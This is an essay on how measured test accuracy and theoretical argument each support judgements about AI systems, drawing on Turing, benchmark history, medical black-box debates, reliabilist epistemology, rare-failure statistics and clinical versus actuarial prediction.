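# Measured Accuracy and Argument in Judging What AI Systems Can Do

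## What is in dispute, and the terms it needs

Anyone judging an artificial intelligence (AI) system, whether to buy it, regulate it or form an opinion of it, can usually draw on a measured record and on argument. The measured record is a count of how many tasks in a set the system got right. Argument here means reasons beyond the system's test results, such as a theorem about computation, an account of how the system works, or a comparison with earlier machines. Often the two agree. The difficulty arises when a system scores well on a task that, according to a respectable argument, it cannot do. People can then trust the score and look for the flaw in the argument, or trust the argument and look for the flaw in the test.

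Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that artificial general intelligence, a machine that matches the general intelligence of human beings, is mathematically impossible. They reason that a computer executes algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, one that keeps evolving, depends on its context and never settles into a stable set of possible states. Mathematics can model such systems only in part and for limited purposes, so they conclude that no program will reproduce what these systems do. The opposing evidence is the fast-rising scores of large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to continue a text) on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Landgrebe and Smith reject this evidence, partly because the text on which developers train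 the models has included test questions. The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) disagrees with them about the theory. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, he finds no generally accepted argument that AI must fail, and he names Landgrebe and Smith's earlier work among those that have not won general agreement.

### Four claims about a system

People who disagree about what an AI system can do often use the same words to defend different claims. They might disagree, for example, about a program that sorts patients' letters to a hospital into urgent and routine.

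The weakest claim is that the program *can* do this. Successes support it if luck and outside help cannot explain them. Failures are weaker evidence against it, since the testers may have set the program up badly. The claim that it sorts letters *reliably* is about frequency, and the direct evidence is a count of correct results over many letters like those the hospital will receive. Whether it is *safe* depends on what it will not do, so the evidence has to cover rare letters and unusual uses. Somebody also has to weigh the harms, since an urgent letter in the routine pile may lead to a death, while a routine letter in the urgent pile may waste a few minutes of a nurse's time. The claim that the program *understands* the letters is about how it arrives at its answers, and the evidence includes persistent questioning, inspection of the mechanism, and argument over what the word requires.

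Reliability implies ability, but few other inferences between these claims hold. A program can be right about 99 letters in 100 and still be unsafe if the one it gets wrong is always about a heart attack. It is also difficult, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform certain dangerous tasks, because performance depends heavily on the test examples and on the prompt (the instruction that a user types). If a test does not reveal a dangerous ability, different prompts still might.

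People agree least about the evidence for claims that an AI system understands something. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by their answers. He compared it to an oral examination, in which examiners find out whether a candidate really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". The result depends a good deal on the interrogator. Rapaport, following Daniel Dennett, contrasts friendly conversation with aggressive probing. An ordinary user may accept a program as intelligent after a casual exchange, while an expert who sets out to expose it finds the gaps.

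### One example, with its numbers

Suppose testers draw 1,000 letters at random from last year's archive, senior nurses label each one, and the program agrees with the nurses on 920. The program's *measured accuracy* is the share of sampled test cases it gets right under a stated scoring rule, here 920/1,000, or 92%. The definition includes the scoring rule because the rule can change the result. In the ImageNet Challenge, a contest in classifying pictures, an answer counted as correct if the right label was among five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, point out that for a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" would earn full marks.

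*Expected accuracy* is the share the program would get right over the whole population from which the testers drew the cases, in this example every letter in the archive. Nobody has observed it, so the measured figure serves as an estimate, with an error that depends on the sample size. For a random sample of 1,000 letters with 92% right, the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000), about 0.0086, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 90.3% to 93.7%. If the program got 92 right out of 100, the measured accuracy would be the same, but the interval would run from about 86.7% to 97.3%. Freiesleben and Zezulka make the same distinction between empirical error and expected error. In AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", on the wider universe of similar questions,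 and warns that the two can differ and need different calculations.

The hospital wants to know the program's *reliability*, meaning how regularly it is right under the conditions in which the staff will use it. Next winter's letters may come through a telephone app, in shorter sentences, during an outbreak of an illness that last year's patients did not have. The interval from 90.3% to 93.7% does not account for such changes, because it applies only to the archive. Extending it to next winter requires assuming that the new letters will resemble the old ones in the respects that affect the program's accuracy.

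An assumption of that sort is a *bridging premise*: it connects a test score, or a theorem, to the system and task in the real world. Freiesleben and Zezulka put the general form in a line of logic, M(F) ∧ A → I. The measurements M on a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply the inference I, and without A the step does not go through. They adopt a comparison with a bridge of several spans, where one failing span can bring down the inference although the others stand. (Their name for the assumptions is validity conditions, which have a section of their own below.)

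### Proofs, mechanisms and past cases

Arguments need bridging premises as much as scores do. How much they need depends on the kind of argument.

In a *deductive proof* the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. Suppose the sorting program uses only the number of times each word occurs in a letter, and ignores word order. Then it must treat "the cough has gone but the chest pain has not" exactly like "the chest pain has gone but the cough has not", since both contain the same words the same number of times. If the first letter is urgent and the second routine, the program gets one of them wrong. No test result can overturn this proof, but its relevance to the hospital depends on two *bridging premises*: that this product only counts words, and that such pairs arrive often enough to matter. The test score limits how common the pairs can be. If they made up a share p of all letters,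 half of them urgent, the program would be wrong on at least p/2 of the total. The measured accuracy of 92% is consistent with the proof, but it means an error rate of about 8%, so p is at most about 16%.

Turing faced an argument with the same structure, which he called the mathematical objection. He had proved that any machine of a certain idealised kind will answer some yes-or-no questions wrongly or never answer them. Critics concluded that machines have a limitation that the human intellect does not. Turing accepted the theorem but challenged the added premise about people, which, he wrote, "has only been stated, without any sort of proof".

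An *argument from mechanism* infers what a system will probably do from how it works. The sorting program weighted each word according to last year's letters, so the name of a drug that came on the market this spring has no weight. A letter about the drug's side effects will probably end up in the routine pile, although other words in the letter may still keep it out. Anyone who makes such an argument has to be right about the mechanism and right that nothing compensates for it.

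An *argument from past cases* draws a conclusion about an unobserved case from observed ones. For example, word-counting programs disappointed other hospitals, so this one will disappoint too. Such an argument is weaker still in form, though it can be strong in practice. Predicting that the next letter will be correct because 920 others were relies on the same kind of inference. The contrast between "data" and "argument" is therefore less sharp than it looks, because we can use a score to predict only by making such an inference.

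### Turing on what machines can never do

The observation is an old one in the debate about thinking machines. Turing discussed a family of objections of the form "you will never be able to make one to do X", where X included being kind, having a sense of humour, learning from experience, using words properly, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. He noted that people usually offered no support for these objections, and he suspected that they came from scientific induction, mostly unconscious. A person has seen thousands of machines that were ugly, served a very limited purpose, and were useless when that purpose changed slightly, and so concludes that machines must have these properties.

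Turing replied that the sample was bad. He attributed many of the limitations to the very small storage capacity of the machines people had met. Until fairly recently, he wrote, a capacity of even a thousand digits had been very rare, while the Manchester computer held about 165,000. He took the complaint that a machine cannot show much diversity of behaviour to mean only that it cannot have much storage. He compared the reasoning to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He thought one has to investigate "a very large part of space-time" to get reliable results.

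He did not reject induction as such, and his remark about sampling applies to optimists too. Someone who takes a thousand test questions as a guide to everything a system will meet is also generalising from a small region. We can use the passage to ask of any argument from past cases whether the limit was a feature of machines in general or only of those that existed at the time.

### How scores replaced promises

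AI researchers in the 1960s promised too much. Freiesleben and Zezulka recall a 1966 student project, under Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, was the strongest critic of the neighbouring fields of machine translation and speech recognition. According to the linguist Mark Liberman's obituary of the speech researcher Fred Jelinek (*Fred Jelinek*, 2010), a committee under Pierce persuaded the US government in 1966 to stop funding research on machine translation. Three years later, Pierce attacked speech recognition in a letter to a journal, writing of "glamour" and "deceit". He declared that a general phonetic typewriter was "simply impossible" unless it had an intelligence and a knowledge of language comparable to a native speaker's. Most American work on general speech recognition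 then stopped.

Jelinek's group at IBM found a way to go on. It compared algorithms by a fixed, automatic measure on stable sets of training and test data. In 1986 Charles Wayne, who was starting a speech programme at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), took up the idea and made whole research groups compete in this way. By the late 1980s DARPA had adopted it for machine translation too. The statistician David Donoho, in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), lists three ingredients of what is now the *Common Task Framework*:

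- a public set of training data with the correct answers;
- competitors who all try to derive a rule for predicting those answers;
- a referee who runs each rule on test data that the competitors have never seen, and reports the score.

NIST was DARPA's referee. It considered neither theories nor demonstrations, so competitors could no longer impress DARPA with them.

According to Liberman, many researchers complained at first that the constant testing made them feel as if they were back in kindergarten. Small improvements then accumulated for decades without any major breakthrough, and by 2010 he could call speech recognition and machine translation quite workable in many applications. The technology has advanced much further since, and Rapaport counts a computer that people can talk to, and that answers questions, as a goal already realised. This does not strictly refute Pierce, because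 of his "unless"; a defender may say that today's systems do have the knowledge of language he asked for. But Pierce was wrong in his practical advice, which, as Liberman reads it, was to leave the general problem alone until the science was ready.

The framework is still in use in its original form. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that in July 2026 NIST announced a programme that tests leading AI models on data their developers cannot see. The framework's founders wanted to answer narrow questions, such as which program transcribed speech with fewer mistakes. Researchers now use benchmark scores to support claims about general capability, and Freiesleben and Zezulka stress that nobody designed the method for that.

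### Two simple answers

One response to the conflict is that *only the numbers count*. Pierce's mistake and the decades of progress that followed support this view. Taken literally, though, it allows us to know very little, since the number 920 concerns only 1,000 letters from last year. The philosopher of science John Norton (2026), in *small-e empiricism*, draws a useful distinction for science as a whole. "Big-E" empiricists hold that only experience can inform us of contingent facts, and that it informs us of nothing beyond its own content. Norton's "small-e" empiricism accepts the first claim but lets experience support conclusions well beyond what anyone has observed, by inferences that rest on facts about the particular domain. Someone who strictly believes that only the numbers count is a Big-E empiricist about tests and is not entitled to predict the next letter, because any prediction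 relies on an argument that the next letter is like the others.

He also has to prefer the wrong program if a competitor has stored the 1,000 test letters with their labels, because that competitor scores 100% against 92%. The reason to reject it is how it got its answers, and that is an argument. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that a strong benchmark result indicates broader ability if the developers did not train the model on the benchmark data and the model learned the concepts that the benchmark was meant to test. The program that stored the letters meets neither condition, but no one could tell that from its score.

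The opposite response is that a good argument outweighs any measurement. Landgrebe and Smith come close to this view, although they do cite measurements, in the form of audits of flawed benchmarks. Part of their case is that the data a system meets in an open environment always differ from its training data, so low test error doesn't guarantee future performance. That may well be true, but a system can succeed without a guarantee. To show that success is impossible, they also need the premise that adequate models of human intelligence will never be available. Anyone who lets the argument override every measurement must be as sure of that premise as of the mathematics, and must know before looking that each new success is either due to a fault in the test or irrelevant.

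The history of linguistics shows the harm this can do. Noam Chomsky argued in 1957 that no statistical model could capture grammar. Presumably neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse order had ever occurred in English, so he reasoned that a statistical model would have to rule out both as equally remote from English, although the first is grammatical. Liberman describes the argument as plausible and effective, and it helped to push statistical methods out of the study of language for years. But it wrongly assumed that a statistical model must treat all unseen sentences alike. Liberman credits Fernando Pereira with showing in 2000 that this is false of statistical models in general. To find this out, someone had to build such a model and compare the two sentences.

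## Trusting a measured record without an explanation

Doctors have long prescribed drugs because of their results, even when nobody could explain how they worked. Aspirin relieved pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how, and psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for more than half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should judge AI systems by their results too. Many of the most accurate systems are *black boxes*, which means that the developers know how they trained the system but no one can follow how it gets from a particular scan or patient file to its answer. Some critics want hospitals to prefer simpler systems that doctors can follow, even where these make more mistakes. London thinks a general rule of this kind would lead to deaths.

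### London's argument

London starts with why people expect experts to explain themselves. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because engineers know nearly all the causes that matter, such as the loads, the materials and the ground. She uses the same knowledge to design the bridge and to explain it, so a good explanation is a sign that the bridge is sound.

He adds that medicine has no such knowledge of most of its causes. Aristotle compared a healer who knows from experience that chicken keeps people healthy with a theorist who knows that light meat is healthy but not which meats are light. He preferred the healer's knowledge when people can't have both, because that is the kind that helps the patient.

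The next premise is that in a field like this, tested findings are often better founded than the theories that would explain them. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make a recurrence less likely. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false, but by then many women had undergone a more damaging operation than they needed. Many people also hoped that large doses of vitamins would prevent disease. Investigators in one trial gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and stopped early because more of them developed cancer and died than in the control group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, and most of them had a plausible theory behind them.

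London adds that doctors are partly black boxes themselves. An experienced doctor who adjusts a treatment to a patient's age and other illnesses uses associations that she cannot fully spell out, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. A computer program at least allows anyone to run it on thousands of cases and count the errors. (How simple formulas compare with clinicians is the subject of the next section.)

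The conclusion follows if the explainable system is the less accurate one. Suppose a clinic screens a population in which 1,000 people have a disease. A black box finds 950 of them and a simpler, explainable model finds 920. Choosing the simpler model sends 30 more sick people home undiagnosed, so its explanations have to do enough good to outweigh that harm. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" when there is no concrete assurance that they do.

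He does attach conditions. Regulators should limit each system to the specific tasks for which it has been tested on data from varied settings. Before doctors use it, a trial should compare it with current practice on outcomes that matter to patients. Hospitals should keep checking its accuracy once it is in use.

The analogy with medicine justifies trust in a system that has come through a trial, but gives much weaker support to one that only has a high test score. The evidence against radical mastectomy came from trials that followed patients to see how they fared, whereas a typical test of a diagnostic program only compares its answers with the labels on stored cases. Critics also see a difference between lithium and a black box that recommends treatments. A doctor who prescribes lithium can look up who took part in the trials and ask whether her patient resembles them. If a program proposes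 an unusual treatment, she may have no trial to look up and may not know which facts about her patient led to the proposal. This matters less for a program that reads scans, since its developers can publish whose scans they tested it on.

### The asthma rule

The best-known case for looking inside a model dates from the mid-1990s. Researchers tested several methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk. Neural networks were the most accurate. These are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights, which people cannot read as reasons. A less accurate method learned readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than the general population.

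The pattern was real, and Caruana (2017) explained its cause in a talk on the project. Doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner. This care brought their death rate below the average. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit could have sent asthmatics home, denying them the treatment that had made the prediction true. The team judged the neural networks too risky and chose logistic regression, an older and simpler statistical method.

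Critics of black boxes stress that measured accuracy could not have exposed the danger, since the patients in the test data had received the same care as those in the training data. Suppose 5 in 100 asthmatics die with intensive care and 15 in 100 would die without it. A model that predicts 5% will do well on any set of old records and will become wrong only when the hospital withholds intensive care because of the prediction.

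Nobody had seen the asthma pattern in the neural network itself. Caruana inferred that the network had "probably" learned it, because the rule-based method had found it in the same data. He also worried that the rules had missed other bad patterns, and it seems they had. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of another talk from 2017, reports similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. The researchers noticed them only when they used a generalised additive model, a newer kind of readable model that adds up a separate contribution from each factor, so that doctors can inspect and correct every one. They believe the old network had learned these patterns too.

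London replies that the model correctly predicted patients' risk of death under standard practice, and that critics blame it for not predicting their risk without treatment. The data recorded who died under standard practice, where asthmatics really were at lower risk. Estimating the risk without treatment is a causal problem, which such data cannot settle unless they also record in detail how doctors treated each patient. His remedy is to work out which question a data set can answer, test the system on that question, and forbid other uses. He thinks readable models bring their own danger, because people who can see an association are tempted to treat it as a cause and intervene on it.

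This account explains what went wrong well, but it is less convincing about how people would have found out. Someone who thought about where the records came from could have predicted the problem without seeing any model, but the team noticed it because there was a rule they could read. They overlooked the same problem with chest pain and heart disease because there was no such rule. A trial of the network in real admissions might also have revealed the harm, but some of the patients in the trial would have suffered it. London's safeguard also depends on argument, because test results alone do not show which question the data can answer. Somebody has to reason about how hospitals treated the patients in the data.

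### From accurate answers to healthier patients

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, use London's phrase against him, arguing that a preference for accurate black boxes may be a lethal prejudice too. Patients benefit from what doctors do with a program's output, which doctors may misread or ignore. Research on *algorithm aversion* has found that people often reject an algorithm's advice even when it would improve their decisions, and that they do so more often when they find the algorithm opaque.

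A less accurate program can lead to better decisions if doctors follow it more often, as some invented figures show. A black box is right in 95% of cases, but doctors follow it only half the time, and they are right in 80% of the cases they decide themselves. Together they are right in 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 80 = 87.5% of cases. A readable model is right in 92% of cases and doctors follow it 90% of the time, so together they are right in 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 80 = 90.8% of cases.

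The objection is strong, but it supports measuring something different more than it supports explanation. If what matters is how well doctors and the program perform together, a trial can measure that, and the black box may still do better in some hospitals. Hatherley and colleagues accept that black boxes could bring large benefits. They reject only the view that accuracy should always take priority, much as London rejects the view that explanation always should.

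The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, which are common in medicine. She would allow a black box in high-stakes decisions only after someone had shown that no readable model could match it. The additive models in the pneumonia research fit her view, since they appeared to be as accurate as neural networks on healthcare problems. If she is right, London's argument does not apply to those cases, because choosing a readable model would not reduce accuracy. Her claim is harder to apply to today's large language models, which have no readable substitute of comparable ability.

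Developers can also meet the demand for explanation by adding a second program that reports, for instance, that the shape and colour of a mole led the first one to its diagnosis. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, object that the second program is usually opaque as well. The doctor then needs a reason to believe that its report is true of the first. One can test the report by changing the colour in the picture and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. But trust in the explanation then rests on a measured record, which the explanation was supposed to supplement.

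A record that justifies a belief may not justify an action. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, distinguishes the "Validation View", on which a doctor may use a system's output if the system has passed established tests of safety and reliability, from the "Explanation View", on which the doctor also needs an explanation of the output. Holm imagines a patient with breast cancer for whom an opaque system recommends removing both breasts. The doctor may have good reason to think the system is right. But doctor and patient are supposed to decide together, and the patient may want to know why this treatment promises more than the others, so that she can weigh it against her own values. Holm concludes that validation is not enough for such decisions, though it may be for others. Durán and Jongsma likewise hold that a reliable algorithm justifies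 belief in its results, but that a doctor needs more than that belief to justify treating the patient.

### Reliability as a ground for belief

London's position reflects an older dispute in epistemology about what makes a belief justified. According to one tradition, the believer must have access to good reasons. Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) defends an alternative called *process reliabilism*, according to which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Eyesight in good light is such a process, unlike wishful thinking. A child who sees a dog is justified in believing that there is a dog, even though she knows nothing about retinas and has never considered how often her eyes are right.

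The philosopher Juan Durán applies the idea to computers under the name *computational reliabilism*. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) says a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose at hand. Reliability depends on the algorithm's propensity, meaning how it would usually perform over an appropriate range of cases if they came up, so a track record alone does not make an algorithm reliable.

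Nobody can observe a propensity directly, so people need signs of it. Durán calls these *reliability indicators* and looks for them outside the algorithm, in the way people build, test and use it. He distinguishes three types:

- *technical performance*, which includes accuracy and error rates, the handling of data, and tolerance to changes in the domain;
- *computer-based scientific practice*, meaning how well the developers have built the concepts, theories and expert knowledge of the field into the algorithm;
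- the *social construction of reliability*, in which scientists and the public debate the algorithm, test it, try to replicate its results, and accept or reject it.

An earlier version, which Durán published with Nico Formanek in 2018, listed four sources of reliability instead: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge.

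Durán's main example shows why he asks for more than accuracy. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, using more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without criminal convictions. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which means that, given a random photograph from each group, it would pick out the criminal about 95% of the time. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, about chance, which they took as evidence that the original result was not an artefact of training. They announced a "law of normality" for the faces of non-criminals. Durán replies that crime depends on laws and on social and economic conditions, and that the network included none of these. In his view the technical indicators were excellent, but the scientific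 ones were missing, and no one was justified in believing that a person was a criminal because the network had classified him as one.

Most readers will agree with this verdict, but it makes computational reliabilism a less pure form of reliabilism than its name suggests. The scientific indicators are arguments about what the outputs could mean, and here Durán lets them override a measured accuracy without showing that the measurement is wrong. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) observe in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that Goldman's child need not know that her eyes are reliable, whereas a police force that buys a robot has to give reasons for thinking that the robot is. They add that most people can give such reasons only by relying on independent certifiers. The certifiers need a description of the system's main parts, design choices and expected problems, so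 the reasons still depend on some knowledge of its inner workings.

### The generality problem

On reliabilism, whether a belief is justified depends on how often the type of process that produced it yields true beliefs, and that rate depends on which cases are counted. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised this problem in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). Suppose a man looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and believes there is a maple tree outside. The process that produced his belief can be classed as seeing, seeing in daylight, recognising a tree by its leaves, forming a belief on an afternoon, or in countless other ways. Each type has its own rate of success. A reliabilist has to say which rate counts before calling the belief justified, and Conee and Feldman found no principled way of choosing that also gave sensible verdicts.

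The hospital with its letter-sorting program faces the same problem. The program sorted 920 of 1,000 letters correctly. Suppose 900 were typed, with 855 sorted correctly (95%), and 100 were scans of handwriting, with 65 sorted correctly (65%). Ten of the handwritten letters mentioned chest pain, and the program sorted 4 of those correctly (40%). A handwritten letter about chest pain now arrives, and the program marks it as routine. We could put the program's reliability at 92%, 65% or 40%, because each is the correct rate for a set that includes this letter. If we narrow the set until it contains only this letter, the rate is either 0% or 100%, and we cannot know which until a nurse has read it.

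Narrow sets resemble the case in hand more closely, but they contain fewer observations. The 95% confidence interval for 65 out of 100 runs from about 56% to 74%. For 4 out of 10 it runs from about 12% to 74%, which is too wide to be of much use. No formula can settle how to weigh closeness against the number of observations, so someone has to decide which differences between letters matter. That requires at least a rough account of how the program works or why it has trouble with handwriting.

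Which set of cases to use depends partly on the purpose of the assessment. A manager deciding whether to buy the program can use the rate over the mix of letters she expects. A nurse deciding whether to check one particular letter should use the rate over the narrowest set for which the hospital has enough cases. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman, quoted in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025), also thinks that any claim of reliability needs a method for choosing the range of cases over which to measure it. A later section covers what happens to a rate when the cases change.

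### Rare and serious errors

Even with the right set of cases, a success rate counts all errors equally. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science who favoured a reliabilist approach to computing in his earlier work, raised this objection in a 2020 talk. He described *statistically insignificant but serious errors*, which are so rare that they barely change the success rate but so egregious that people should stop regarding the algorithm as a source of knowledge. For example, a program with an excellent record of identifying suspects from pictures of their faces might one day place an innocent person at the scene of a crime. In Humphreys's view, that one error can be enough reason to stop considering the program reliable.

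Durán illustrates the objection with the rocket Ariane 5, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds into a flight. Its guidance software tried to store a number for horizontal velocity in a space too small to hold it. The software had always worked on the previous rocket, Ariane 4, so judged by how often it had worked, it was reliable until it failed.

Durán's answer depends on the sort of error. A random fault, such as a one-off miscalculation, leaves the algorithm as reliable as before. To find out whether the fault is random, users should run the algorithm again under similar conditions. If independent runs produce the identical error, it is almost certainly systematic, and one of the reliability indicators must have been at fault. An indicator can be *inadequate* because it holds only under certain conditions. For example, a program tested on uncovered faces may fail when people wear masks,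 and users should then suspend their trust until the conditions return or the developers improve the program. An indicator can be *incorrect*, like the facial measurements that were supposed to reveal criminals, and users must give it up once a better one is available. An indicator can also be *missing*. NarxCare, an American system that flags possible misuse of prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name, a possibility nobody had considered. Durán relies on scientific and public debate, and on people checking critical outputs, to address such gaps.

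He concedes that these conditions will probably not cover every case. But he thinks Humphreys asks for more than any theory of knowledge can provide, since all algorithms make errors, some of them serious.

The proposal to rerun the program has limited use. Ordinary software does the same thing each time it gets the same input, so a repeated error shows only that the cause lies in the program or the data. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a dangerous answer that appears once in a thousand runs may still reflect a lasting tendency. In the Ariane case, no one could launch the same rocket twice. Durán accepts this point, which a reviewer raised, and would treat the case as one of an incorrect indicator. His conditions are more useful after a failure, when people have to decide what to believe about the system, and give little help in estimating how likely the first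 serious failure is.

Schmidt and Blatt address a different gap in the theory. Durán requires an algorithm to be right "most of the time", and they ask how often that is. They answer that it depends on the consequences of an error. In an example they borrow from epistemology, a man believes from memory that his bank is open on Saturday, so he drives past the queue on Friday. If a mistake would cost him a small fine, we may grant that he knows the opening hours. If a mistake would be disastrous, we expect him to check, and may deny that he knows. Philosophers call this effect of practical stakes on knowledge *pragmatic encroachment*, and disagree about whether it exists.

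Schmidt and Blatt apply it to a robot that draws radiation maps for the police. False beliefs about radiation could kill people, so the process that forms beliefs about it must produce true ones at a very high rate to count as reliable. They count the officer who reads the map as part of the process. The current map shows radiation from solid objects only, so an officer in a contaminated laboratory will read it correctly if he knows this but may walk into danger if he doesn't.

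One can accept the practical advice without deciding whether pragmatic encroachment is true. Those who reject it can treat reliability as a plain frequency and consider the stakes when deciding how high that frequency must be before someone acts on it. On either view, a hospital should want separate error rates for urgent letters put in the routine pile and routine letters put in the urgent pile, and should set a much stricter limit on misplaced urgent letters.

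### How many trials a rare failure takes

A strict limit is only useful if testing can show that a system meets it. Suppose a system has passed n independent trials without a failure. If its unknown failure rate is p, the chance of passing them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for small p gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*.

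With n = 300, the bound is 3/300, or 1%, so a program that has made no mistakes in 300 trials could plausibly still fail once in every hundred. The calculation also requires the trials to be independent. If the 300 letters are 30 letters in ten slightly different versions each, the bound is closer to 10%.

The problem is worse for rare kinds of case. If 1 letter in 100 describes a heart attack, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 10 of them. If the program sorts all 10 correctly, the exact upper bound on its failure rate for such letters is still about 26%. The hospital would then know the program's overall accuracy to within about two percentage points but very little about its accuracy on the letters that matter most. It can reduce this problem by testing the program on 300 heart-attack letters from older archives. But that works only for dangers that somebody has anticipated, and nobody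 at NarxCare would have thought to test pet owners separately.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculates how far self-driving cars must drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet is no worse, its operator needs n ≈ 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving nonstop at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years. After one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the fleet's actual death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles.

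Operators can shorten the wait by counting more frequent events, such as injuries or minor collisions, but they then need the bridging premise that a car with fewer small accidents will also have fewer fatal ones. This premise may fail if the software handles everyday traffic very well but behaves absurdly in a situation that arises once in ten million miles. Developers also keep changing the software. Miles driven by last year's version are evidence about this year's only if the changes have made nothing worse, and that assumption also needs an argument.

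Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA had reached a similar conclusion about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Engineers commonly required less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer and 340 years on a thousand.

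Butler and Finelli also considered a way around the problem. Several teams write the same program separately, and the aircraft follows the majority. If each of three versions fails on one input in 10,000 and the failures are independent, two of them fail together on only about 3 inputs in 100 million. Testers would need about 30,000 trials of each version, compared with about 100 million for a direct test of the combined system. But the calculation assumes independence, and programmers working separately tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Anyone who asks three AI models a question and accepts the majority answer makes the same assumption, although the developers may have trained all three on much of the same text. They pointed out that the assumption is as hard to test as the system itself, because measuring how often the versions fail together requires running them long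 enough to see it happen.

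## Statistical rules against expert judgement

Psychologists compared measured records with expert reasoning long before there were AI systems to judge. The best-known work on the subject is *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) by Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota. Meehl asked whether an expert who thinks about a case can predict what a person will do better than a formula that combines the recorded facts in a fixed way. His examples included whether a prisoner would commit another crime if released and whether an applicant would do well at law school.

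To compare an expert with a formula fairly, researchers take a set of people whose outcomes they know or will learn, and give both the same information about each person. These should be people whose records were not used to build the formula. The information can include test results, life history or an interviewer's impressions, provided that someone records it in a form the formula can use. The expert and the formula each produce a prediction, and the researchers count how often each was right. Meehl called a prediction *clinical* when a person combines the facts in his head, and *mechanical* when a step-by-step procedure combines them. A mechanical rule based on how often things happened in past cases is *actuarial*, like the tables insurers use to set premiums.

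The formula can be very crude. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Benjamin Recht, 2025) describes the earliest comparison Meehl found, from Illinois in the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 factors that might predict whether a man would keep to his parole, such as his age, his offence and whether he had ever held a job. He scored each factor 0 or 1 and added up the points. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Using a pass mark of ten points, Burgess then compared his method with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men who had come before the parole board.

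| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas the points gave a prediction for every man.

### What the comparisons found

By 1954, about 20 studies had compared statistical methods with expert judgement. The statistical method did at least as well as the experts in every one, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). The largest review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), covers 136 studies of human health and behaviour that tested both. The statistical method was substantially more accurate in 63 studies, the experts were substantially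 more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in 65. On average, the statistical method was about 10% more accurate.

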